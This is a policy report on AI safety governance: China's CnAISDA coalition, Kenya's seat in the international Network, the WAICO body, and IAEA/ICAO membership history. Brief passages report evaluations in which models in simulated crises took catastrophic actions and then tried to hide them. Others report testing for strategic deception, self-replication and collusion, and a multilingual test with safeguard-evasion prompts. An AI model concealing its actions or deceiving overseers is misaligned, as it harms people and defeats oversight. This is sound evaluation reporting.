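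Advice to government is the hardest function to judge from outside. In China, professors often carry policy ideas to the leadership, so Xue and Yao may achieve more in a private conversation than a small agency could with a report. In April 2025, the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI, which Singer and colleagues saw as a possible sign of such influence. The official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks" and a call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The timing is consistent with this, but the leadership has many other advisers, and the party had called for supervision of AI safety before CnAISDA existed.

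### Safety testing in China

Most of the safety testing that Chinese companies must do concerns what a chatbot says. Three national standards on generative AI took effect in November 2025, and the main one covers 31 risks, from breaches of "core socialist values" to discrimination and commercial misconduct. The standards are formally recommendations, but companies must submit test data when they register a service. An early preparatory document also mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the drafters removed these risks and did not restore them.

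Testing for frontier risks has therefore depended on institutions that choose to do it, several of which belong to CnAISDA. CAICT runs rounds of safety assessments and invited companies to register for the first batch of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies that expect to do badly may not register. BAAI has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

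In a more unusual study, researchers at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute placed 12 leading models in simulated crises, such as a war or a pandemic, and let them make decisions as autonomous agents. Across 14,400 runs, many models chose a catastrophic action without any malicious prompt and then tried to hide it. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous and more prone to deceive. A simulation cannot show what the same model would do with real weapons, but it tests behaviour, whereas a quiz about chemistry or hacking tests only knowledge.

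The fullest Chinese evaluation came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025. Together with Concordia AI, the laboratory first wrote a framework for managing severe risks. The testers consider where a model will be deployed, who or what might use it to cause harm, and which capability would make the harm possible. For each risk, they then set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at the level of danger that developers should not accept. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and one between the two lines is in the yellow zone.

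The laboratory applied this scheme to 18 Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that no model crossed a red line, and that none crossed even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, though some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone.

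This is the same kind of work that the British and American institutes do. The Shanghai testers used Inspect, the British institute's software, although China is not a member of the Network. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on how far their choice of risks and methods had converged with Western practice.

The results need more caution than the methods. The laboratory also builds AI models, so it was setting the danger thresholds for its own industry. A green rating from 2025 is also not evidence about the models of 2026, which can break into networks that earlier models could not. The laboratory's update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added harder hacking scenarios and a test of how agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. It covered five areas, which did not include biological and chemical weapons. In August 2026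 Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring project using different measures, reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

All these papers carry the names of the institutions that produced them. CnAISDA can claim credit for bringing the authors together, but it did not commission a common test or combine the papers' results into a national assessment, as a single institute might have done.

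### From Paris to the end of 2026

Singer and colleagues proposed in their study that the July 2025 conference in Shanghai would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence, based on how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. CnAISDA succeeded in drawing attention to safety by organising the conference's first plenary session on the subject. The speakers included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and CAICT's head, who warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. CnAISDA had less success in securing commitments, since the most specific outcome was the revised company pledges.

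A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed evening session on evaluation, standards and cooperation at the same conference. More than 70 people came, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, which are all Network countries. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, did not name the foreign guests, so it is unclear whether any worked for an AI safety institute.

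The programme would have suited a Network meeting. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automating evaluations and said that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and tests that others can reproduce. This is close to what the Network's members had agreed in February. Xu Wei, a colleague of Yao's, spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced a "maturity model" for grading safety capability. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards and what role safety institutes should play. Afterwards the organisers announced no agreed standard, joint test or results.

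Other bodies produced the main Chinese safety documents of that period. TC260, a national standards committee, wrote a 90-page report on AI agents, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* described. In September 2026, the committee issued the third version of its safety governance framework.

Also in September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and about AI's use in biology. CnAISDA's members may well have advised on these documents, but a foreign institute looking for China's official position would have had to read other bodies' papers.

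Official contact with Network members has also gone through other channels. In May 2025 Britain and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Beijing. Diplomats chaired it, and the Chinese side included officials from the planning agency, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The list did not include CnAISDA, whose founders had said three months earlier that it would speak for China.

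The dialogue was between governments, so CnAISDA's absence does not count heavily against it. Still, the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* describes a formal agreement between the British and Australian institutes, and no Network member has announced one with CnAISDA. China's clearest technical cooperation with a Network country is with Singapore, which worked with BAAI.

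### Did WAICO replace it?

By September 2025, China had recently proposed a world AI organisation, now called WAICO. That month, the Geopolitechs newsletter's *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that WAICO would soon replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. It also predicted that the internet regulator would handle domestic rules while WAICO represented China and its allies abroad.

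WAICO was founded on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CnAISDA held its closed session in the same city two days later, and its organisers repeated that it represented China in exchanges with safety institutes. So the prediction, taken literally, was wrong, at least as of that summer.

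It was better at predicting which organisation would get more political support. Xi spoke at the conference where WAICO began, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing, while CnAISDA had a closed evening session. If Chinese leaders have one AI organisation in mind when they talk to foreign governments, it is surely WAICO.

But WAICO and CnAISDA do different jobs. WAICO is an organisation of 29 countries, so it cannot be China's national counterpart to the British or Japanese institute. Even if it one day runs its own tests, China would still need someone to represent it when specialists compare methods. CnAISDA could survive in that role, though with less prestige than its founders had hoped for.

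A greater threat to CnAISDA may come from inside China. In his July speech Xi referred publicly to "loss of control" of AI, apparently for the first time. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies was less sure what Xi meant, since Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control or reliance on domestic technology. If Schaefer is right, the state will need an organisation that can test models on a deadline. It could build up CnAISDA, but a ministry might find it easier to give the work to CAICT, which already has the staff and contacts.

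### Whether it could fill a seat

The Network would find it hard to justify rejecting CnAISDA over its form, because it admitted two countries that had no institute, and Canada and France, both members, have coalitions of their own. CnAISDA has a public statement of government support, and its members have more experience testing frontier models than some countries in the Network could have had when they joined.

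CnAISDA's lack of staff is a more serious problem, but it can be solved. In a joint test, somebody has to agree the set-up, run the models and explain any odd scores. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could do this, and already uses the British software. Tsinghua, whose address and telephone number CnAISDA uses, could handle the correspondence. The other members would need to know that the laboratory was acting for the coalition and not only for itself, and a short written mandate from the government could confirm this.

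Confidentiality is a harder problem because eight institutions would share one seat, and CCID has a military-industry arm. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to foreign organisations. The listing does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage technical contact. No American official would send sensitive test results to such a group, but Network members could still work with it on definitions and published methods.

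Agreements reached in the Network might not take effect in China. CnAISDA cannot order DeepSeek to run a test, and it does not write the national standards. Most Network members have no power over companies either, so this is more a reason to keep expectations modest than to exclude CnAISDA. The best way to bring an agreed method into Chinese practice would be through CAICT, which could use it in its own assessments.

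China could avoid some of these difficulties by sending a single institution. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would bring the most relevant technical work, while CAICT would bring the closest ties to industry and the ministry. But choosing either would reopen the contest that the coalition was meant to end, and Beijing has little reason to do that when nobody has offered China a seat in the network. CnAISDA currently serves as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute for meetings with other institutes, but a foreign government interested in testing would still do better to contact one of its members.

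## Kenya's seat and the absence of other Global South countries

Kenya, unlike China, is a member of the Network. It is the only member from the Global South, a collective term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. It is also the only member to have signed the agreement that set up WAICO, the organisation China founded in July 2026. India and Brazil are not members, though their economies are far larger than Kenya's.

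### How Kenya got in

Adan and colleagues noticed that Kenya had joined the list of members after Seoul but, like the US government, they gave no reason.

The most likely explanation is Kenya's diplomacy over the previous year. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed Philip Thigo, a Kenyan, to a 39-member advisory body on AI, where he was one of six Africans. In March 2024 Kenya co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and President William Ruto made Thigo his special envoy on technology. No other African country had such a post, according to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. American officials who wanted an African partner therefore had an obvious contact, in a country they already knew well. Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, points to Kenya's long-standing ties with Washington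 and to the Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco operations in Nairobi.

Opoku advises other African governments to pursue membership of such bodies rather than wait for an invitation. The advice is sensible in general, but he does not describe Kenya applying for membership. He also runs an index of African AI governance and presents Kenya as a model, so his account is admiring.

### The office behind the seat

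Kenya sends the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology instead of an institute. According to Opoku, the office is part of the Office of the President and the foreign affairs department. It is a diplomatic office, whereas most members send technical bodies.

Thigo represented Kenya at the San Francisco launch, and KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* quoted him calling the country a founding member. The two days of technical talks covered AI-generated content, the testing of large models and the risks of advanced systems. Most of the agenda was about AI's dangers, but Thigo emphasised access to it in his speech to the full meeting. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reported that he said shared approaches to safety should "ensure the benefits of innovation are accessible to all nations".

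The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology has a wide range of duties. Its *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that in a single month its staff talked to Uber about cleaner transport, briefed the leaders of the armed forces, trained diplomats for foreign postings and promoted a food trade fair. They also worked on Kenya's AI policy and helped narrow 40 proposed uses of AI to 17 priorities.

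The newsletter gives no staff or budget figures. It also doesn't mention the Network, although the members published their list of agreed points on testing only a month later. That omission is weak evidence, because a newsletter is publicity and a poor record of technical work. The office's workload is better evidence, because with so many duties it is unlikely to have many people free to test models.

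The closest thing to safety testing in the newsletter is a planned AI Safety Prize Challenge. Staff and the Centre of AI Security and Access, an outside organisation, discussed how to design the challenge and judge the entries. A prize could be a cheap way to find Kenyan researchers with the right skills, but the office would still have to hire them.

Kenya has been more active in diplomacy. In September 2026, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Kenya was working on a declaration on AI safety with several countries, including Australia and Britain, and that its African effort would focus on protecting children. Australia and Britain both belong to the Network, so Kenya's seat may have helped it find them as partners. But Thigo attributed the momentum to a meeting between Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France, and the declaration does not appear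 to be a Network project.

### What a test in Kiswahili can find

Kenya made its clearest technical contribution as a participant in the Network's second joint test, a multilingual exercise led by Singapore. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both an AI model and human reviewers graded the answers.

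The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability varied too. The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture and that human reviewers need clearer instructions.

An average can easily hide such differences. In a hypothetical test where nine in ten prompts are in English and the rest are in Kiswahili, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests in English but only 80% in Kiswahili would have an overall refusal rate of 93.5%, even though it fails four times as often in Kiswahili. Any country whose languages make up a small part of the test faces this problem.

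The same problem affects the Network's advice to check AI graders against a sample of human judgements. A mostly English sample is weak evidence of how well the grader reads Kiswahili. Testers would need a separate check for each language, with people who speak it.

The Network's members are mostly rich countries, but they have accepted that safeguards may work differently depending on where people use a system, a concern that matters greatly to poorer countries. The list of agreed points that AISI published in February 2026 therefore includes testing across languages and cultures.

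A language could be tested without the backing of a member government. The testers included Telugu, spoken mainly in India, and Farsi, although neither India nor Iran belongs to the Network. They left out Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi, each of which has hundreds of millions of speakers. Testing ten languages was already a lot of work, and any short list would leave out important ones. But Brazil and India could not argue for Portuguese and Hindi from inside the Network.

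Language is also the easiest gap to spot, but a perfectly translated test can still use the wrong scenario. The Network's third joint test examined fraud, and what counts as a realistic fraud depends on how people pay. Opoku reports that M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, has 34 million customers in Kenya. A Kenyan tester would think of a scam that runs through M-Pesa, while a tester in Ottawa might start with a bank account or a company's email.

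### A member of both organisations

Kenya is one of WAICO's 29 founding members. Eight more countries had joined by the end of July 2026, and all 37 are listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body* also includes Kenya in its list of African members. The lists differ on which of the two Congos signed, so at least one contains an error.

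The official Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), gives less detail. It names the signatories for China and five other countries, and Kenya is not one of the five. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the later signatories as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, none of which is in the Network. Good but second-hand evidence therefore indicates that Kenya is the only signatory in the Network.

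| | Signed the WAICO agreement by August 2026 | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| In the Network | Kenya | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Republic of Korea, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States |
| Outside the Network (selected countries) | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa | Egypt, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

The Kenyan government does not appear to have publicly explained why it signed, but the decision fits its earlier foreign policy. In 2025, after Ruto's dealings with Beijing annoyed American politicians, allAfrica's *Ruto's China Pact Sparks U.S. Ire, Kenya Stands Firm On Defending Sovereignty* described Kenya as "hedging", or keeping up relations with several powers to avoid depending on one.

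Kenya did much the same with AI in 2026. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, its digital minister, William Kabogo Gitau, announced talks with the United States. Munga quotes him on "integration into the American AI stack", the stack being the chips, models and software that American companies sell together. In July Kenya signed the Chinese agreement, which offered training and technology. Nyambura, in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*, reported that Kenya signed a joint declaration with the American company Anthropic in September on skills, research, safety and public services.

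Munga lists Kenya, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa as "swing states" that could adopt either American or Chinese technology. She warned in June that the United States was losing time, since no African country had signed one of its technology agreements or joined Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains. Kenya's signature the next month seems to support her, but the Anthropic declaration suggests that Kenya had not picked a side. The term "swing state" suggests that a country must eventually choose, but Kenya has so far gained from not doing so.

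Kenya's membership of both organisations probably has little effect on what other Network members tell it, though it might make them more careful. Members can share their most sensitive methods with a smaller group, and China can read published guidance anyway. Kenya could also notice when the two organisations start to define the same thing differently, but its technology office would need somebody with time to follow both.

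### India and Brazil

India announced its own institute in January 2025, two months after the Network's launch. A year later, while still not a member of the Network, it hosted the AI Impact Summit, where the Network's members planned to meet.

It is unclear whether India ever asked to join. The American government published the list of members before India's institute existed, and the Network has admitted nobody since, so the timing does not suggest a refusal aimed at India. The Indian institute's structure as a coalition would not be an obstacle either, since Canada's and France's institutes are also coalitions.

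India may also have preferred to build its own forum. Before the summit, the High Commission of India in Nairobi (2026) complained that a few countries and companies held most of the world's AI resources, which it said limited the development of AI suited to local languages and societies. More than 40 African countries were expected at the summit, according to the Kenyan technology office's newsletter. During the summit, India signed a letter of intent with Italy and Kenya to develop AI platforms, mainly for Africa, according to NE Herald's *AI alliance unveiled India Italy Kenya sign strategic tech deal*. A government that can bring together dozens of countries needs a seat in a group of ten less, though it could easily have both.

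Staying outside the Network did not push India towards China, since India has not signed the WAICO agreement. Brazil has signed it, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, citing Reuters, lists Brazil among the founders. It is also unclear whether Brazil wanted a Network seat. Its signature in Shanghai does not show that the Network turned it away, since Kenya belongs to both the Network and WAICO.

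WAICO was easier to join than the Network. Developing Telecoms reports that WAICO's agreement sets no conditions based on a country's values or system of government. Georgia and Tanzania joined two weeks after the founding ceremony, when their ambassadors to China signed the agreement. It is unclear whom a country such as Brazil would ask to join the Network.

Brazil could also work through the G20, a forum of major economies whose presidency it held in 2024. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, treats that presidency as a way for Brazil to promote rules that favour development. It groups Brazil with India as countries that want control over their own technology and regulation. If that is right, both governments might hesitate to join a body that Britain coordinates and whose first chair was the United States.

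### What a country needs in order to take part

A seat is useful only to a country with people who can do the work. The British institute needed months and outside specialists to build Zero Energy, its simulated company network. But the best model's twelve attempts on it cost a total of only about $2,000, which almost any government could afford.

Computing power is therefore a smaller barrier to testing than people often assume, though it is a huge barrier to building advanced models. Cai and Guan cite a count of 4,438 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. The count is crude, because it ignores size and gives China only 369, fewer than Britain. But Africa clearly has far less capacity than the United States.

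A tester can run a closed model on the company's computers, so it needs its own hardware mainly for open-weight models. In February 2026 an Italian-backed programme offered 130 African innovators 1.5 million hours on GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, according to SUFE's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026), a Shanghai university's copy of the organisers' announcement. Split equally, that would give each about 11,500 hours, enough to run eight GPUs continuously for two months. This would be plenty to test many open-weight models but far too little to train one near the frontier. The supply in Kenya may also grow, because the African company Cassava Technologies plans to install 3,000 advanced Nvidia chips there, which could provide 1.5 million hours in about three weeks.

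Access to unreleased models is a much harder problem, and money does not solve it. Adan and colleagues thought that companies gave models to the American and British institutes largely because those governments had power over them. Kenya has no such power over OpenAI. Kenya's declaration with Anthropic gives it a direct relationship with one leading developer, but the declaration covers cooperation on skills and research, which is much less than early access to a model with its safeguards off.

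Security requirements widen the gap. Adan and colleagues warned that some of the information companies share might be unsuitable even for some of the Network's core members. The concern is reasonable, but a country without access to sensitive work also finds it difficult to train people to do it.

Attending the Network's meetings is also difficult for Kenya. They have been held in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, and each one means an expensive flight for a Kenyan official, perhaps a visa, and a week away from the office's many other duties. Singapore or Canada can send several specialists to cover different workshops, while a single envoy can attend only one at a time.

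Funding may also compromise the independence of a Kenyan testing centre. The International Science Council (2026) found that most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. If an AI company paid for the centre, users might reasonably doubt the centre's assessment of that company's model.

Opoku argues instead that the gap between Kenya and most other African countries "isn't resources" but coordination. He is probably right about getting a seat, since appointing an envoy costs very little. His argument is less convincing for the work that follows, because a joint test needs people to write prompts, run models and check answers.

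### The cost of an institute in every country

Adan and colleagues objected that simply adding members to the Network might be wasteful if every country had to set up an institute just to join. The likely expense supports their objection. At the typical budget and staffing of 2024, an institute in each of Africa's 54 countries would cost a total of $540 million a year and need well over a thousand specialists, most of whom would be testing the same few American and Chinese models.

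However, some of their work would not duplicate what is done elsewhere. A test of whether a model can write malware produces much the same result in Lusaka as in London, but the results of testing medical advice in Bemba, a Zambian language, would depend on where the test is done. Countries could sensibly share most of the work on dangerous capabilities and keep local testers for local languages and services.

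Regional institutes are one way to share Kenya's seat, an idea that Adan and colleagues took from others. The EU's membership shows that the Network can accommodate a regional body, but the EU is an unusually easy case because it has its own budget and laws. The African Union has 55 members and adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, yet its governments do not always act together. More than 30 countries signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali in 2025, but Kenya did not. People Daily's *Why Kenya’s decision not to sign Africa’s AI Declaration is risky* cited insiders who called this a deliberate pause, not a rejection. An African institute would need a place to base its staff and someone to speak for it, and Kenya could hardly claim either role automatically.

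In Southeast Asia, the difficulty would be geopolitical. Singapore is in the Network, while seven of its neighbours, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, have signed the WAICO agreement. A regional institute that brought them together could be very useful for work on languages, but the US government might object if the institute also received sensitive findings from the Network.

Existing regional efforts mostly teach people to build and use AI. A centre at JKUAT, a Kenyan university, helped found the UN-supported Artificial Intelligence Capacity Development Network in July 2026, according to the university. Its graduates might later staff a testing institute, but this training is not yet a regional plan to test models. In Latin America, Brazil gained influence through its G20 role without the support of a regional institute.

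Associate or observer seats would cost less than any institute, but the tiers that Adan and colleagues proposed could disadvantage Kenya. Core members were meant to have an established institute or equivalent national body, and Kenya's diplomatic office may not qualify. The same reform could therefore admit a dozen developing countries to the Network and remove the vote of Kenya, the only one that is already a member.

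Shared funding avoids that problem. Adan and colleagues suggested a common fund to pay for a secretariat and working groups. This would also allow members that could not otherwise afford it to take part. Contributions could be voluntary at first and later depend on the size of each economy, as they do in some international organisations. The fund could accept money from charities or companies if it clearly disclosed this. Bodies for nuclear and aviation safety already help poorer states.

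A drawback of a fund for travel and a few salaries is that governments that pay the most tend to expect the most influence, but the fund would be small compared with the British institute's budget. Two Kenyan specialists working full time on joint tests would probably add more to the guidance than several new members that only send a diplomat.

### Neither one bloc nor passive takers of rules

Cai and Guan sort the countries of the Global South by what they can do and what they want. They reject the view of these countries as a group waiting for help, which all these proposals risk adopting. They also reject the opposite view, that developing countries act together as a third force beside the United States and China.

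Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian countries try to balance the rules of larger powers, while India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seek technological and regulatory autonomy. Small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean largely rely on regional and UN bodies. Cai and Guan expect these groups to cooperate on particular problems, such as affordable computing power or data in local languages, rather than form a lasting bloc.

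Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Pragmatic pluralism*, using 327 official documents from the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the G20. They used a language model to sort the texts by theme, checked quotations by hand and then mapped how the themes connected. All four bodies had the same ten priorities, including education, work and gender equality, but proposed different ways to pursue them. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, the EU relies on legal compliance, while ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users. Turobov and colleagues call such methods functionally equivalent, meaning that different rules can achieve similar results.

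That would help the Network, because countries could use its measurements without copying any member's laws. But official documents record what governments intend, and two policies with the same aim may work very differently. The study's larger claim, that these forums are rejecting a choice between Washington and Beijing, is also doubtful. The United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20, so those two forums do not represent only other countries.

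Kenya provides better evidence that developing countries can set an agenda. In December 2025 it proposed a resolution on AI's environmental effects at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, and the assembly adopted it. Opoku reports that the UN's environment agency must now study AI's use of energy, water and minerals, and its electronic waste. The Network's agreed points on testing do not mention any of these.

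The technology office's newsletter shows a similar difference in priorities in its account of a January 2026 forum in Nairobi, where participants wanted discussion of AI in the Global South to become less "risk-centric" and pay more attention to practical results. They worried about unreliable power, scattered data and pilot projects that never grow. Better tests could help with some of these problems, since a health ministry needs to know whether a chatbot works before buying it. The Network's guidance would be more useful to that ministry if it covered reliability on a weak internet connection as well as resistance to misuse.

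Cai and Guan argue that a seat matters less than the ability to evaluate models, oversee government purchases, build datasets and obtain computing power. They propose an international fund to develop these abilities and agreements to recognise one another's testing tools. Their emphasis suits China, which presented WAICO at the same Shanghai conference as an organisation for closing the AI gap. But it also sets a demanding standard for WAICO, because they warn that adding developing countries to a list of signatories is easy. Kenya is now on two such lists, but its technology office still has to find people to run the tests.

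## How the IAEA and ICAO came to include almost every country

Kenya joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear material, within two years of independence. Most other newly independent states eventually joined too. The IAEA's *List of Member States* listed 180 members in November 2024, and ABC 17 News reported 181 in December 2025. Timor-Leste will become the 182nd when it deposits its acceptance of the founding treaty, according to the Chinese news report *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (华声在线, 2026).

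ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, had 193 member states in June 2026. The only UN member outside it is Liechtenstein, which has no airport. Most states outside the IAEA are tiny too, such as Kiribati and Nauru, though NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* also lists North Korea as a non-member.

The IAEA and ICAO both started with a limited group of countries, and each spent decades without a major power as a member. People who want a global body for AI often cite them as models.

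### The rules on joining

The NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the Statute, the treaty that created the IAEA. Under Article IV, members of the UN or its specialised agencies could become founding members by signing the Statute within 90 days and then ratifying it. Any other state needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors, which runs the IAEA between annual meetings, and then approval from the General Conference, where every member has one vote. Both bodies must decide whether the applicant is "able and willing" to carry out the obligations of membership.

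Existing members therefore vote on newcomers, as in a club, but applicants can read the criteria and know who will apply them. The Network, by contrast, has published no admission procedure.

ICAO's rules, now the most widely accepted technical rules in the world, date from the Second World War. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, was open to the wartime allies, states associated with them, and neutral countries. A former enemy needed four-fifths of the votes in ICAO's Assembly and the consent of any country it had attacked during the war. Japan joined only in 1953 and West Germany in 1956.

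### Twelve countries write the IAEA's Statute

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the UN in December 1953. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the IAEA's archives to reconstruct what followed. The United States first worked on a draft with seven other countries. In July 1955 it sent the draft to the Soviet Union, and a month later to 84 states, 40 of which commented.

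Twelve countries negotiated a new version of the IAEA's Statute in Washington in the first half of 1956. They included the main Western powers, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. When 86 states met in New York that autumn to approve the text, the twelve and their supporters were reluctant to change what they called a "delicate balance". Liberia proposed guaranteeing Africa its own seat on the Board, but lost the vote. Seventy states signed the Statute, which took effect on 29 July 1957.

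A few governments wrote the IAEA's basic rules, and most of the world could only accept or reject them. This somewhat weakens the case for the IAEA as an open alternative to a club. But the United States showed its draft to the Soviet Union, its main rival, before the text was fixed, and the Soviet Union then helped to rewrite it. The United States took no comparable step with China before the Network's launch.

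### China joins and North Korea leaves

In the 1950s two governments claimed to represent China, one in Beijing and the other in Taipei. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia wanted to invite Beijing to the IAEA's founding conference, but the government in Taipei took China's place in the agency and held an elected seat on its Board in 1963. In October 1971 the General Assembly gave China's UN seat to Beijing, and the IAEA's Board recognised Beijing that December.

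Beijing did not apply to join the IAEA until 1983. By then China had had nuclear weapons for 19 years and was the only nuclear-armed country outside the agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). The head of its delegation, Wang Shu, said China would seriously consider IAEA inspections but did not promise to open its reactors. He also said China would refuse to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

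The other members admitted China anyway, on 11 October 1983, in the resolution *Application by the People's Republic of China for Membership of the Agency* (1983). Its membership began in January 1984. According to an IAEA record, China's agreement to inspections took effect only in September 1989, and China joined the NPT in 1992. The members had let in a nuclear power with few conditions, which shows that they did not treat trust as an entry requirement. China accepted more obligations after joining, but this doesn't prove that membership was the cause, since China was opening up to the world in many other ways at the time.

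North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and left in 1994. In 1992, inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. It then refused to let them examine two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board cut off most technical aid to North Korea, which gave up its membership within days. Inspectors kept a limited presence until the government expelled them at the end of 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

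IAEA membership gave North Korea technical help, which its leaders valued much less than a bomb. A near-universal body can attract states with such benefits, but it has little influence over a government that wants something else more.

### The Soviet Union, China and Taiwan in ICAO

The United States invited more than 50 countries to Chicago in November 1944 to agree on rules for civil aviation after the war. The Soviet Union accepted and then pulled out days before the conference began, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland. The delegates signed the convention without the Soviet Union on 7 December, and it entered into force on 4 April 1947, according to ICAO's official list of the parties, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*.

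The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, although Poland and Czechoslovakia had been members since the 1940s. By then its airline, Aeroflot, was flying to London, Tokyo and New York. No public decision by ICAO had kept the Soviet Union out, so its absence looks more like China's years outside the IAEA than China's position in the Network today.

The People's Republic of China entered ICAO by replacing the government in Taiwan as China's representative. In November 1971, weeks after the UN voted to do the same, ICAO's Council recognised Beijing as China's only legitimate representative. Beijing took up membership in February 1974 and won a seat on the Council the same year.

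Taiwan lost its place as a result and has never regained it. Its officials attended the Assembly in 2013 as guests of the Council's president, but ICAO did not invite them in 2016 or afterwards. Taiwan still manages busy airspace, and it follows ICAO's standards because its airlines could hardly operate abroad otherwise. It has to learn about changes to them through other governments and industry bodies, and it cannot vote on those changes.

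Similarly, the IAEA still inspects Taiwan's nuclear material under an agreement that involves the United States. Taiwan therefore complies with two sets of rules that it can no longer help write. This is good evidence that governments can be brought to follow rules without having a seat, although Taiwan had very little choice and a large power usually has more.

### What the standards achieved without them

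ICAO's members adopted most of its basic technical standards, on matters such as pilots' licences, air traffic control and airworthiness, before the Soviet Union joined. The standards spread across Western Europe, the Americas and the newly independent countries of Africa and Asia. Soviet pilots who flew to those places had to obey local rules based on these standards.

At home, the Soviet Union built its own airliners and certified them by its own rules. Aviation was therefore partly divided, with a common system on international routes and a separate one inside a very large country. ICAO membership did not remove every difference either. China still assigns cruising altitudes in metres, while most countries use feet, and ICAO's standard on units permits both.

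The Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the beginning, so the agency's standards could gain wide acceptance more easily. In 1961 the IAEA published rules for transporting radioactive material, which became the basis of rules for ships, aircraft and lorries around the world. In the 1970s experts from its member states wrote the first set of safety codes for nuclear power plants. China helped write neither, but when its new nuclear regulator issued its own rules in 1986, it drew heavily on the power plant codes.

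This is the clearest case in either body of China adopting technical rules that others had written, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. China had already joined the IAEA, and it had started building its first nuclear power plant only the year before, so it needed rules quickly and had few established practices to give up. In AI, Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier, and Chinese laboratories already run their own tests. China's position today is closer to that of the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which could follow other countries' rules abroad while ignoring them at home.

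### Membership without equal influence

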